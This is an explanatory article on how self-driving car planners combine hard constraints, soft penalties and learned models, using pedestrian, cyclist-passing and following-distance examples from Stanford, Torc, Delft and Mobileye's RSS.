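# Combining explicit rules with learned trade-offs in self-driving cars

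## How a self-driving car chooses what to do

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Sensors measure the surroundings, and software interprets the measurements. A component called the planner then chooses a trajectory, which is the car's path for the next few seconds and its speed at each point along that path. The car follows the trajectory for a fraction of a second, and then the planner chooses again.

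Some requirements for a self-driving car's trajectory are limits, such as the minimum gap to leave when passing a cyclist. Others are matters of degree, such as how much to slow down for a pedestrian who will probably stay on the pavement. Engineers can write either kind into the software by hand or train a model to learn it from examples of driving, and many systems combine the two methods.

### From the camera to the brakes

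The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) reduces driving to four questions in its safety report: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how the classical software design handles them. Once the car has located itself on a map, perception detects and classifies the objects around it. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory for the car, and control turns it into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

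Suppose a pedestrian is standing at a kerb and a car is approaching at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The car's perception system has to identify the shape as a person and locate them. Someone about to step out and someone waiting for a friend can stand in exactly the same spot, so the prediction system needs other cues to estimate intent. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, trained a model that uses gaze, head orientation, hesitation, distance from the kerb and the speed of nearby vehicles to estimate the probability that a person intends to cross. It reached an F1 score of 0.9 on a set of 110 videos, but 0.78 on a larger and more varied set (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The model took cues such as hesitation from people's written descriptions of the videos, which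 a car would not have.

The pedestrian is watching the car, too, so the car's own behaviour changes the forecast. Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, simulated this encounter. One part of their model gives the chance that a pedestrian accepts a gap of $\tau$ seconds before the car arrives:

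$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.2(\tau - 5)}}$$

Based on the gap alone, the modeled chance that a pedestrian crosses is about 8% at 3 seconds, 23% at 4 seconds and 99% at 9 seconds. A similar curve rises as the car visibly brakes and the gap stops shrinking. The model combines the two, giving the gap a little under two thirds of the weight. Real pedestrians are more complicated than this. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares its simulation with human data in which pedestrians accept the same gap in seconds more readily when the car is going faster. Its simulated pedestrians sometimes start to cross and then give up, more often in dense traffic.

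The planner in Amann and colleagues' simulation considers every metre of road up to the pedestrian and every fifth of a second up to ten seconds. For a pedestrian 30 metres away, that makes about 1,500 combinations of position and time. The planner computes a smooth trajectory for each combination, and a filter removes those the car could not physically drive. To score each remaining trajectory, the planner multiplies the car's discomfort, the pedestrian's expected waiting time and the progress each of them makes by weights that the researchers set by hand. It then adds the discomfort and waiting time, subtracts the progress, and chooses the trajectory with the lowest total.

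When the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car drives on at constant speed. Braking would make the ride slower and less comfortable, and the model predicts that at such a short gap it would hardly make the pedestrian more likely to step out. At 40 metres, the car brakes clearly enough for the gap to grow, and the pedestrian goes first. At 90 metres, the pedestrian has ample time to cross anyway, so the car speeds up slightly. Amann and colleagues call these results preliminary because they have not yet tested the planner with real pedestrians. A more interesting problem is that no term in the sum represents right of way. At a marked crossing where drivers must yield by law, driving on at 30 metres would be illegal, but with these weights the planner would still choose it.

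Control then carries out the start of the chosen trajectory, and the whole cycle begins again. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a research planner from the company Torc Robotics that looks three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. (MPC is model predictive control, the technique of optimising a few seconds ahead, carrying out the first step and optimising again.)

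### Limits, costs and rankings

A hard constraint is a limit that no chosen trajectory may break, whatever the benefit, such as "never steer more sharply than the wheels can turn". A soft constraint is a limit that a trajectory may break for a stated, usually high, penalty, such as "crossing the lane line adds 50 points". A cost function is the formula that adds up a trajectory's weighted drawbacks, for instance $3 \times \text{seconds of delay} + 50 \times \text{lane crossings}$. A priority order ranks the requirements, so that a lower one matters only when choosing between options that are equal on every higher one. In *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, Arnström and Garofalo (2025) give the example of a car that must avoid collisions, then stay on the road, then keep to the speed limit. Their method takes the options that satisfy the top requirement, keeps those that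 violate the next one least, and continues down the list.

Giving a rule a very large weight is not the same as giving it a high rank, as the Torc planner illustrates. Hajieghrary and colleagues sort its rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort, efficiency) with penalties that differ by orders of magnitude. Only the bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Avoiding a collision is a soft constraint with the heaviest penalty. If it were hard and every available trajectory broke it, the optimiser would have no plan to return.

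However, because the rules are soft and the planner minimises a single total, a large enough gain in comfort can in principle outweigh a small breach of safety, as Hajieghrary and colleagues point out. The penalty is also very small for tiny breaches. A breach of size $s$ adds $\rho s^2$ to the total, where $\rho$ is the tier's weight, so with $\rho = 10{,}000$ a breach of 1 adds 10,000 but a breach of 0.01 adds only 1. In the tests, compliance even with the top tier settled just below 100%.

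### Learning from examples and from rewards

A learned planner takes its choices from a trained model. The simplest way to train one is by imitation: collect recordings of people driving and adjust the model until it does what they did. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write the quantity to minimise as

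$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the human driver did in it, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's choice is from the driver's. Given enough clips of drivers approaching kerbs, the model will learn to slow down for some pedestrians and not others, without anyone having written down what distinguishes them.

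Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back. When a model trained on these recordings drifts a little, it enters a situation it has hardly seen and errs again, and the errors compound. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites ChauffeurNet, whose designers added artificially disturbed trajectories to the training data so that the model had recoveries to learn from. Rare events are harder to handle this way, because recordings of near-disasters are scarce and people do not react to them consistently.

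Reinforcement learning dispenses with the human example. The model drives, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts itself so as to collect more. Rahmani and colleagues give the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward typically covers progress, lane keeping, comfort and the avoidance of collisions, and ordinarily a person has to write it. So the weights of the cost function come back with their sign reversed, along with the difficulty of choosing them. Training takes millions of interactions, hence the reliance on simulation, and what works on simulated pedestrians may not carry over to real ones.

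Imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other fairly well. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach in which imitation produces a competent, human-like driver and reinforcement learning then improves how it handles rare and dangerous cases. Rahmani and colleagues cite a Waymo experiment of this kind that used more than 100,000 miles of real driving data, in which the reward signal made the planner markedly more robust in difficult situations.

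### Black boxes and readable results

Critics often call learned planners black boxes because people can observe their inputs and outputs but can't read off the reasons for their decisions. An engineer at the company can print out every number in the network, but in general no single number stands for "slow down near people at the kerb". The Torc planner, by contrast, records in every cycle how far its trajectory breached each rule, so an engineer can look up afterwards which rule it broke. Hajieghrary and colleagues note that learned planners offer little of this information.

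How much of a car's decision people can inspect depends on the architecture. In a modular system, engineers build perception, prediction and planning separately, and each stage passes a readable result to the next. If the car fails to slow for a pedestrian, they can check whether perception missed the person, prediction gave too low a probability, or the planner weighed the risk badly. However, these results leave out information. An entry reading "pedestrian, half a metre from the kerb" omits the pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, which a human driver would have noticed. Guan and colleagues add that engineers may tune perception to score well on detection tests that have little to do with planning.

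An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering and braking commands. PilotNet, an early example, learned to steer from camera images by training on recordings of human drivers. Some later designs also skip the intermediate steps. Others train the network on side tasks as well, such as detecting objects and estimating depth, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes. Guan and colleagues argue that the term has broadened and no longer implies that a system lacks internal structure. They call a system end-to-end if training shapes all its parts towards the final driving behaviour.

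Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a network whose components exchange learned numerical codes that people cannot read, but which also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road elements. Waymo uses these descriptions for simulation and training, and a separate layer uses them to check trajectories before the car follows them. They do not fully explain the car's choices, because the unreadable codes also affect which trajectory is chosen. If the car slows down and a pedestrian is on the list of detected objects, that does not prove the car slowed because of the pedestrian.

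### Absolute or graded, written or learned

A requirement can be absolute, meaning that nothing can outweigh it, or graded. It can also be either written by a person or learned by a model from data. Discussions of rules and learning tend to confuse these two distinctions. "Rule" suggests a requirement that is absolute and written, while "learned" suggests one that is graded. Those pairings are common, but all four combinations are possible.

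The steering bound in the Torc planner is absolute and written. The penalty for making the pedestrian wait, in Amann and colleagues' simulation, is also written, since a person set its weight, but it is graded, so enough passenger discomfort can outweigh it. A graded requirement can also be learned through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded driving to the reward that would explain it. From recordings of many drivers at many kerbs, it might infer how much delay people accept to reduce risk by a given amount, though Rahmani and colleagues point out that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

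Constraints that are both absolute and learned are unusual. *DRIVE* (2025) comes close with a planner that has written hard limits on speed and on the distance to the car in front, plus a score, learned from demonstrations, that is low when the car's movement resembles expert driving. *DRIVE* uses a soft constraint to keep the score under a threshold. If a designer made that constraint unbreakable, the planner would have an absolute limit on its trajectories that was learned from demonstrations rather than written by a person.

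Keeping the questions apart prevents some mistakes. For example, a planner trained with a huge penalty for collisions has a strong but graded tendency to avoid them, rather than a hard constraint against them, even if it never crashes in simulation. Engineers who want a hard constraint have to add one, and there are several ways to insert a rule into a learned planner.

### The "if" in front of every rule

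A written rule has no effect until the software recognises that the rule's triggering condition is met, for example that a school bus is showing its stop signal or that a person is on the crossing. This condition is much easier to overlook when the rule is written in plain English than when it is written in code.

In the Torc planner, the traffic-light rule includes the factor $\max(0,\, 1 - d/R)$, where $d$ is the distance to the stopping point and $R$ is the radius within which the rule applies. Beyond $R$ the factor is zero and the rule has no effect. Without the floor at zero, the factor would be negative beyond $R$, and the formula would reward the car for accelerating towards the light. The rule on following distance has a switch that is 1 for a road user the system is tracking and 0 otherwise. The collision rule covers three tracked road users at a time, so it does not protect a pedestrian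 who is not among them, however heavy the penalty.

Some triggers for rules can come from a map. Waymo's staff, for example, map crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs before the cars drive in an area. The car depends on perception and prediction for what a map cannot supply, such as the colour of a light, a temporary stop sign or a person stepping off the kerb. Perception and prediction are largely learned, and Waymo (2021) states that every major part of its software uses machine-learning models. Even an absolute rule about stopping for school buses will therefore not be applied if a learned model misses the bus's signal.

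Such models usually return a probability, but a hard rule requires a yes or a no, so someone has to choose a threshold. Ashayer and colleagues chose theirs mainly to maximise the F1 score, which counts a missed pedestrian and a false alarm as equally bad. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but on the road a missed pedestrian can die, while a false alarm may delay the car by a few seconds. Whoever sets the threshold for the rule has to decide how many needless stops to accept in order to prevent one miss.

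## Passing a cyclist: Stanford's planners with constraints and costs

A car comes up behind a cyclist riding slowly along a two-lane road with a double yellow line down the middle. The car can pass within its lane, which takes it too close to the cyclist, leave a proper gap by illegally crossing the line, or stay behind, perhaps for several minutes. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) proposed a way to decide which of these considerations a planner should treat as limits and which as costs.

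### Costs as consequences, constraints as duties

The proposal is based on a parallel between control engineering and moral philosophy. A planner that minimises a cost function selects actions by their predicted results, which is also how consequentialists judge acts. Hard constraints resemble the duties and prohibitions of deontological ethics, which apply whatever the results.

Gerdes and Thornton start with a cost function that has nothing moral in it. It makes the car follow a desired path without jerking the wheel:

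$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \left|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\right|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the predicted distance from the desired path at the $i$-th of $N$ moments, $\delta$ is the steering angle, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are weights. Because the formula squares the error, drifting 0.4 m off the path adds four times the penalty of drifting 0.2 m. Raising $C_2$ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path.

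An engineer could in principle keep adding terms until the formula covered everything that matters, including injuries. Gerdes and Thornton see several problems with this. A car that minimised total harm might injure its own passengers to spare other people, which would upset its owner. A car that mainly protected its passengers would give little weight to pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian hurts the passengers less than hitting another car. Gerdes and Thornton also repeat an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive. If cars did this reliably, riders would have a reason not to wear helmets.

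These calculations also need information that the car doesn't have. Recognition software makes mistakes and may not detect a person's posture or which way they are facing. Detailed injury estimates are of little use when the software can't reliably identify what the car is about to hit.

To put safety above comfort, an engineer could weight a collision a thousand or a million times more heavily than a change of steering angle. Weights that far apart can make the optimisation numerically unstable, so that the steering commands jump about or become extreme. Gerdes and Thornton prefer to make collision avoidance a constraint, so that the car steers as abruptly as it has to, however uncomfortable that is.

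### Ranked rules for collisions, costs for traffic law

Gerdes and Thornton adapt their constraints from the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. An automated car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that would break one of the first two rules.

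Asimov's robots had to prevent harm, whereas these rules cover only collisions, so the car only needs to sort objects into three classes. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a poor result, such as extensive property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They expect such cases to be very rare, and they think people might accept them in return for a car that clearly puts human life first. The car must still classify objects correctly, because a cyclist mistaken for a roadside object would get the lowest priority. None of the three rules sets a passing distance, so a car that passes 10 cm from a cyclist's elbow without touching it complies with all of them.

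Gerdes and Thornton suggest that planners treat traffic law as a cost, not as a fourth rule below these three. Their argument rests mostly on how people drive. Drivers roll through stop signs, exceed speed limits by a few miles per hour, and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked vehicle. They seem to weigh traffic law against time, safety and the chance of a fine. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely.

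The Stanford researchers argue from what drivers do to what cars should do, and that step needs more support than they give it. Their main reason is public acceptance, since a car that obeys every rule to the letter will hold up traffic and annoy people. But they also admit that a robot programmed to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling".

### The blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton simulated the difference on a straight two-lane road with a shoulder on the right. An obstacle blocks the car's lane, so the car can brake, move into the oncoming lane, or pass on the shoulder.

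With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, which stranded its passengers and made the obstruction longer for the traffic behind. With soft constraints, the car passed on whichever side had the lower cost. It passed on the left when the centre line had a low cost, as it might in a marked passing zone. A hard constraint against collisions allowed this only when no vehicle was coming. When the centre line had a high cost, the car used the shoulder.

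That high cost matters because a constraint against collisions only works for vehicles the car has detected. A no-passing line can mark a place where drivers can't see far enough ahead to pass safely, and the car's sensors may also miss oncoming traffic there. In such places, Gerdes and Thornton would keep the cost of crossing the line high, no matter how much of a hurry the passengers are in.

The simulations cover one simple scene with the obstacle in plain view, so they illustrate the method but don't measure its safety. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, went on to test an autonomous vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. She described the options to the technology magazine New Atlas, using the example of an obstacle that fills half the lane. If the line is a strict constraint, the car stops. If it is a cost,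 the car can cross it as little as possible, which takes the passenger uncomfortably close to the obstacle, or swing out and leave plenty of room. The close pass is also dangerous if the obstacle is a cyclist.

### When no trajectory satisfies every constraint

Suppose the car has a hard constraint to stay 1.5 m from cyclists. While it is standing in a queue, a cyclist rides up alongside and stops half a metre away. The car now violates the constraint and cannot immediately restore the gap. Engineers call such a problem infeasible because no trajectory satisfies all the constraints. Each constraint they add makes infeasibility more likely.

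The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra number $s$ that measures how far the car falls short of the constraint. The planner chooses $s$ along with the trajectory:

$$\text{minimise } J + \rho s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap} \ge 1.5 - s, \quad s \ge 0$$

If $s$ is 0, the original constraint applies in full. If $s$ is 1, a gap of half a metre is acceptable, but $\rho$ is added to the total. The optimiser can now always find an answer, and the penalty discourages a large shortfall. Gerdes and Thornton rank their three collision rules by giving each its own slack variable, with the largest weight on pedestrians and cyclists.

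They describe the result as a constraint that normally holds and becomes a very high cost only when the problem is infeasible. That is true only if $\rho$ is large enough, because the optimiser will choose a positive $s$ whenever that lowers the total, even if the original problem had a solution. The engineer therefore needs a $\rho$ so large that no reduction in the other terms can offset the penalty, but very large weights bring back the numerical trouble that Gerdes and Thornton raised as an objection to a single cost function. Alternatively, the engineer could solve the problem with the hard constraint first and add slack only if that fails, or rank the rules without weights, as the company nuTonomy did with its rulebooks.

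### The cyclist in numbers

Suppose the lane on the road with the double yellow line is 3.5 m wide and the car is 2.0 m wide. The cyclist's outer edge is 1.0 m from the kerb, and the required gap is 1.5 m. To leave that gap, the car's near side must be 2.5 m from the kerb, which puts its far side at 4.5 m, or 1.0 m over the centre line. If the car stays in its lane, its near side is at most 1.5 m from the kerb, so the gap is at most 0.5 m.

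Suppose, with invented weights, that a plan's cost is 100 points per metre of missing gap, 20 per metre over the line and 1 per second of delay. Passing with the full gap adds 20 points, and squeezing past within the lane adds 100. Staying behind adds one point for each second until the cyclist turns off.

If the oncoming lane is clear, the car crosses the line once the wait exceeds 20 seconds. If oncoming traffic blocks that lane throughout, the car squeezes past the cyclist once the wait exceeds 100 seconds. The problem always has a feasible solution, since the car can stay behind the cyclist. It breaks the gap rule only because the planner weights 100 seconds of delay more heavily than a metre of clearance.

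Making either rule a hard constraint changes the behaviour as follows:

| Passing gap | Centre line | If the oncoming lane is clear | If traffic fills the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cost | Crosses if the wait exceeds 20 s | Squeezes past if the wait exceeds 100 s |
| Hard constraint | Cost | Crosses if the wait exceeds 20 s | Stays behind |
| Cost | Hard constraint | Squeezes past if the wait exceeds 100 s | Squeezes past if the wait exceeds 100 s |
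| Hard constraint | Hard constraint | Stays behind | Stays behind |

The third row is the worst for the cyclist. The car may never cross the line but may reduce the gap, so it eventually passes at half a metre even though the oncoming lane is empty. An engineer who makes traffic law a hard constraint to be cautious gets this result unless the gap is also a hard constraint.

The shape of the penalty also affects how much room the car leaves. With the penalties above, a car that is $x$ metres over the line has a total penalty of $20x + 100(1-x)$, which keeps falling until $x = 1$, so a car that crosses at all leaves the full gap. Many planners, including Torc's, square their penalties. The total is then $20x^2 + 100(1-x)^2$, which is lowest at $x = 0.83$. The car now passes the cyclist at 1.33 m, 17 cm less than the required gap, even when the road beside it is empty.

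Delay is also awkward to include. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the usual planning horizon at about 10 seconds. A planner that considers only the delay within its horizon counts at most 10 points of delay, so it would follow the cyclist indefinitely. For the car to pass, an engineer has to add either an estimate of the remaining wait or a penalty for the time already spent behind the bicycle.

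### How much delay a metre is worth

A team at Delft University of Technology has studied nearly the same situation twice. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road with a double yellow line and no oncoming traffic. They scored four trajectories from the viewpoints of three people: a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to avoid delay, and a cyclist who wants space and doesn't want a car behind them for long. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

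The cyclist's part of the formula helps to explain this odd result. At each moment, the cyclist's satisfaction is

$$e^{-0.2\,(d_{th}-d)} \times e^{-0.2\,(t-t_{th})}$$

where $d$ is the car's distance from the cyclist, $t$ is how long it has been following, and $d_{th}$ and $t_{th}$ are the thresholds at which discomfort begins. (While the car is on the comfortable side of a threshold, that factor is 1.) A car that is one metre too close lowers the score by 18%, and so does a car that has followed for one second too long. The method then averages the score over the whole trajectory, so a close pass that lasts a moment hardly registers, while discomfort from following keeps growing. Few cyclists would agree to that exchange rate, and it is hard to notice in a pair of constants that both happen to be 0.2.

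Suryana and colleagues propose using the method to check trajectories from an existing planner. The ranking changes when they vary the weights. A hard constraint on the gap would have removed the closest pass before scoring.

Asking people is another way to settle priorities. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The researchers described a commuter with an important meeting, a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed, a double yellow line and an empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the line, depending on the circumstances. That supports the second row of the table, where the gap is firm and the line is negotiable. But the sample was small and recruited partly through the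 researchers' own contacts, and a ranking of priorities doesn't establish how many seconds of delay justify crossing.

### Passing distances in law

A designer can often take the size of the gap from the law. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 m in built-up areas and 2 m elsewhere. Many US states require three feet (0.91 m), and Pennsylvania requires four (1.22 m). Squeezing past at half a metre would meet none of these requirements. On the example road, a car would have to cross the centre line by 0.4 m to leave three feet, or by 1.5 m to leave 2 m.

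The laws differ on whether a driver may cross the centre line to leave the required gap. In Germany a driver may not cross a solid centre line to overtake, so one who can't leave the full gap within the lane has to stay behind the cyclist, as in the bottom row of the table. Pennsylvania and Colorado let drivers cross the centre line in a no-passing zone to overtake a cyclist when it is safe, as in the second row.

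California's three-foot law lets a driver pass closer when traffic or road conditions prevent leaving three feet, but the driver must slow to a reasonable speed and may pass only when this would not endanger the cyclist. This exception works like a slack variable, except that it depends on a judgement about danger rather than a penalty measured in seconds. A planner for all these places needs a different arrangement of constraints and costs in each, as well as different distances.

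### A stricter view of traffic law

Gerdes later took a stricter position on traffic law. The paper he co-wrote with D'Amato and colleagues holds that a car must obey explicit traffic rules unless breaking one is necessary to avoid an imminent collision. Saving time no longer justifies breaking one. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes a case that would qualify, in which a car crosses a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle when there is no oncoming traffic. A car that can safely follow a cyclist faces no imminent collision, so on this view it stays behind unless local law lets it cross.

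D'Amato and colleagues allow more freedom where a rule calls for interpretation. For example, if the law lets drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, the planner may count a double-parked vehicle as one. It is less obvious whether a moving cyclist counts. The researchers concede that strict compliance will sometimes slow the car down, and they want developers who object to a rule to take it up with regulators. One advantage is that the cars' behaviour changes when legislators change a traffic rule.

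The newer paper also drops the ranking of road users. Suppose a pedestrian steps out so close that braking alone can't prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car should cross the double yellow line and steer around the pedestrian. If a vehicle is coming in that lane, the car should stay in its own lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. Under the 2016 rules, it would have had to swerve into the oncoming vehicle, since pedestrians ranked above vehicles. D'Amato and colleagues reason that the car owes a duty of care to each road user separately and may not endanger one to rescue another.

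### A pedestrian the car can't see

All of these rules depend on the car knowing who is there. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated a car approaching a crosswalk with a large parked vehicle blocking the view. She used a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The planner continually updates the probability that someone is crossing and picks the speed with the highest expected total reward.

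Reaching the end of the road earned 100 points. Failing to yield to a crossing pedestrian lost 50, and driving faster than 6 metres per second with no pedestrian in view lost 5. A planner like this doesn't need a threshold for deciding that a pedestrian is present, because a 10% chance of a 50-point penalty counts as a 5-point penalty. However, it treats yielding to a pedestrian as a cost rather than a constraint, and one penalty for failing to yield is only half the reward for finishing.

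Thornton compared this planner with a simpler one that slowed in proportion to how much of the scene was hidden. With a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, the simpler planner slowed, sped up once the view improved, and narrowly missed the person. Thornton's planner slowed to about 2 metres per second and crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to steer round. Its steering software planned over a shorter distance at low speed, so it didn't find a way past in time. When the pedestrian stood in plain view, both planners stopped for them, though Thornton's barely got round the parked vehicle before doing so.

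She calls the results preliminary and blames the first failure on excessive caution. The approximation she used may also limit the planner. It assumes that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step, so the planner assigns no value to edging forward for a better view, which a human driver would do. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) also reports running a crosswalk planner of this type in real time on an experimental car on a closed course.

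## Mobileye's safe-distance formulas around a learned planner

Gerdes and Thornton put constraints and costs into a single optimisation. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, separates them. One component, which may be a trained model, plans the driving, and a set of formulas limits what it may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua named these formulas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

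Mobileye turned to formulas because it doubts that test driving can show a planner to be safe enough. By its figures, people cause about one death per million hours of driving, so showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the planning software. Mobileye argues that simulation doesn't solve this because a new planner may do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones.

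### Five rules and a checker

RSS formalises five rules of ordinary driving. A car must not run into the car in front, cut in so closely that the driver behind can't react, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it can't see, and it must prevent an accident if it can do so without causing another.

A situation is dangerous, in the RSS sense, when two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but that is harmless if the sideways gap is adequate. The proper response is what each road user must do once a situation becomes dangerous, and it depends on which gap became too small last. If it was the lengthwise gap, the car behind brakes. If it was the sideways gap, whoever is drifting towards the other stops drifting.

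In the Intel and Mobileye slides *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Weast calls the arrangement "doer-checker". An AI-based planner proposes an action, and RSS, a separate trajectory checker, accepts or rejects it before the car acts. If RSS rejects the action, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre called the proper response.

Within those limits, the planner can make any trade-off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe one that chooses ten times a second among roughly 10,000 manoeuvres, such as overtaking a particular car or following two seconds behind it. It scores manoeuvres on things like comfort, speed and keeping to the route. They would use machine learning where a manoeuvre's value depends on what comes after it. For example, if a car is stuck behind a slow truck shortly before its exit, the value of overtaking depends on whether the car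 can get back in time.

### The following distance, term by term

Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as possible. The car behind needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case speeds up during that moment. The required gap is the distance the rear car covers before it stops, minus the distance the front car covers.

- During the response time $\rho$, a rear car travelling at speed $v_r$ covers $v_r\rho$.
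- If it accelerates at a rate $a$ throughout that time, it covers an extra $\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$.
- Its speed is now $v_r + \rho a$. A car braking steadily at rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so the rear car needs $(v_r+\rho a)^2/(2b_{min})$.
- The front car, starting at speed $v_f$ and braking at $b_{max}$, covers $v_f^2/(2b_{max})$ before it stops.

Together these give

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right)$$

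Take two cars at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 3 m/s², $b_{min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{max}$ = 8 m/s². The terms are 6.9, 0.4, 29.6 and 12.1 m, so the gap must be about 25 m. Other assumptions give quite different answers at the same speed:

| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 15.0 m |
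| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 12.57 m/s² | 29.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 36.9 m |

The two-second rule that human drivers learn would give 27.8 m.

The value of $b_{min}$ is both an estimate and a commitment, because the car must brake at least that hard whenever the gap becomes too short. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² lets the car follow 10 m closer but makes it brake 50% harder when it has to respond. The engineer therefore settles this trade-off between traffic flow and comfort once, at design time, and the car does not keep revisiting it while driving.

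Choosing $b_{max}$ means assuming a limit on how hard the car in front will brake. Weast lists six real cars, from a 1996 Honda Civic that brakes at 8.19 m/s² to a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3 at 12.57 m/s². All six brake harder than the 8 m/s² assumed in the example. If the Porsche braked at its limit with the RSS car 24.9 m behind, and the RSS car responded as poorly as the formula allows, the RSS car would hit the Porsche at about 21 km/h.

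Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher $b_{max}$ covers more cases but makes the car more timid. With no limit, the car must treat everything ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, since these define what one driver may reasonably expect of another. Whoever chooses the values trades some safety for progress, and the planner must then keep the resulting distance, whatever it might gain by driving closer.

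### Why the checker always has an answer

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is an induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe gap, which must become unsafe before any collision. When it does, the gap is still just large enough for the proper response to work, because the safe distance is defined that way. The rear car brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the lengthwise part with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and carries the result over to executable code.

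RSS also avoids the infeasibility that Gerdes and Thornton handled with slack variables, because it limits the car's movements instead of requiring a gap. When a cyclist stops too close alongside, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards them. With several road users nearby, the car works out a limit for each one and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that these limits don't contradict one another. For instance, RSS never requires a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because the car in front might be braking.

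### Sideways gaps and right of way

The sideways rule uses the same reasoning. Imagine that two road users side by side both veer towards each other for the response time and then correct. If neither is moving away at the start, each uses up

$$s = u\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(u+\rho a)^2}{2b}$$

where $u$ is their sideways speed towards the other and $a$ and $b$ are now sideways rates. The required gap is $s_1 + s_2 + \mu$, with $\mu$ a small margin for the wobble in anyone's steering.

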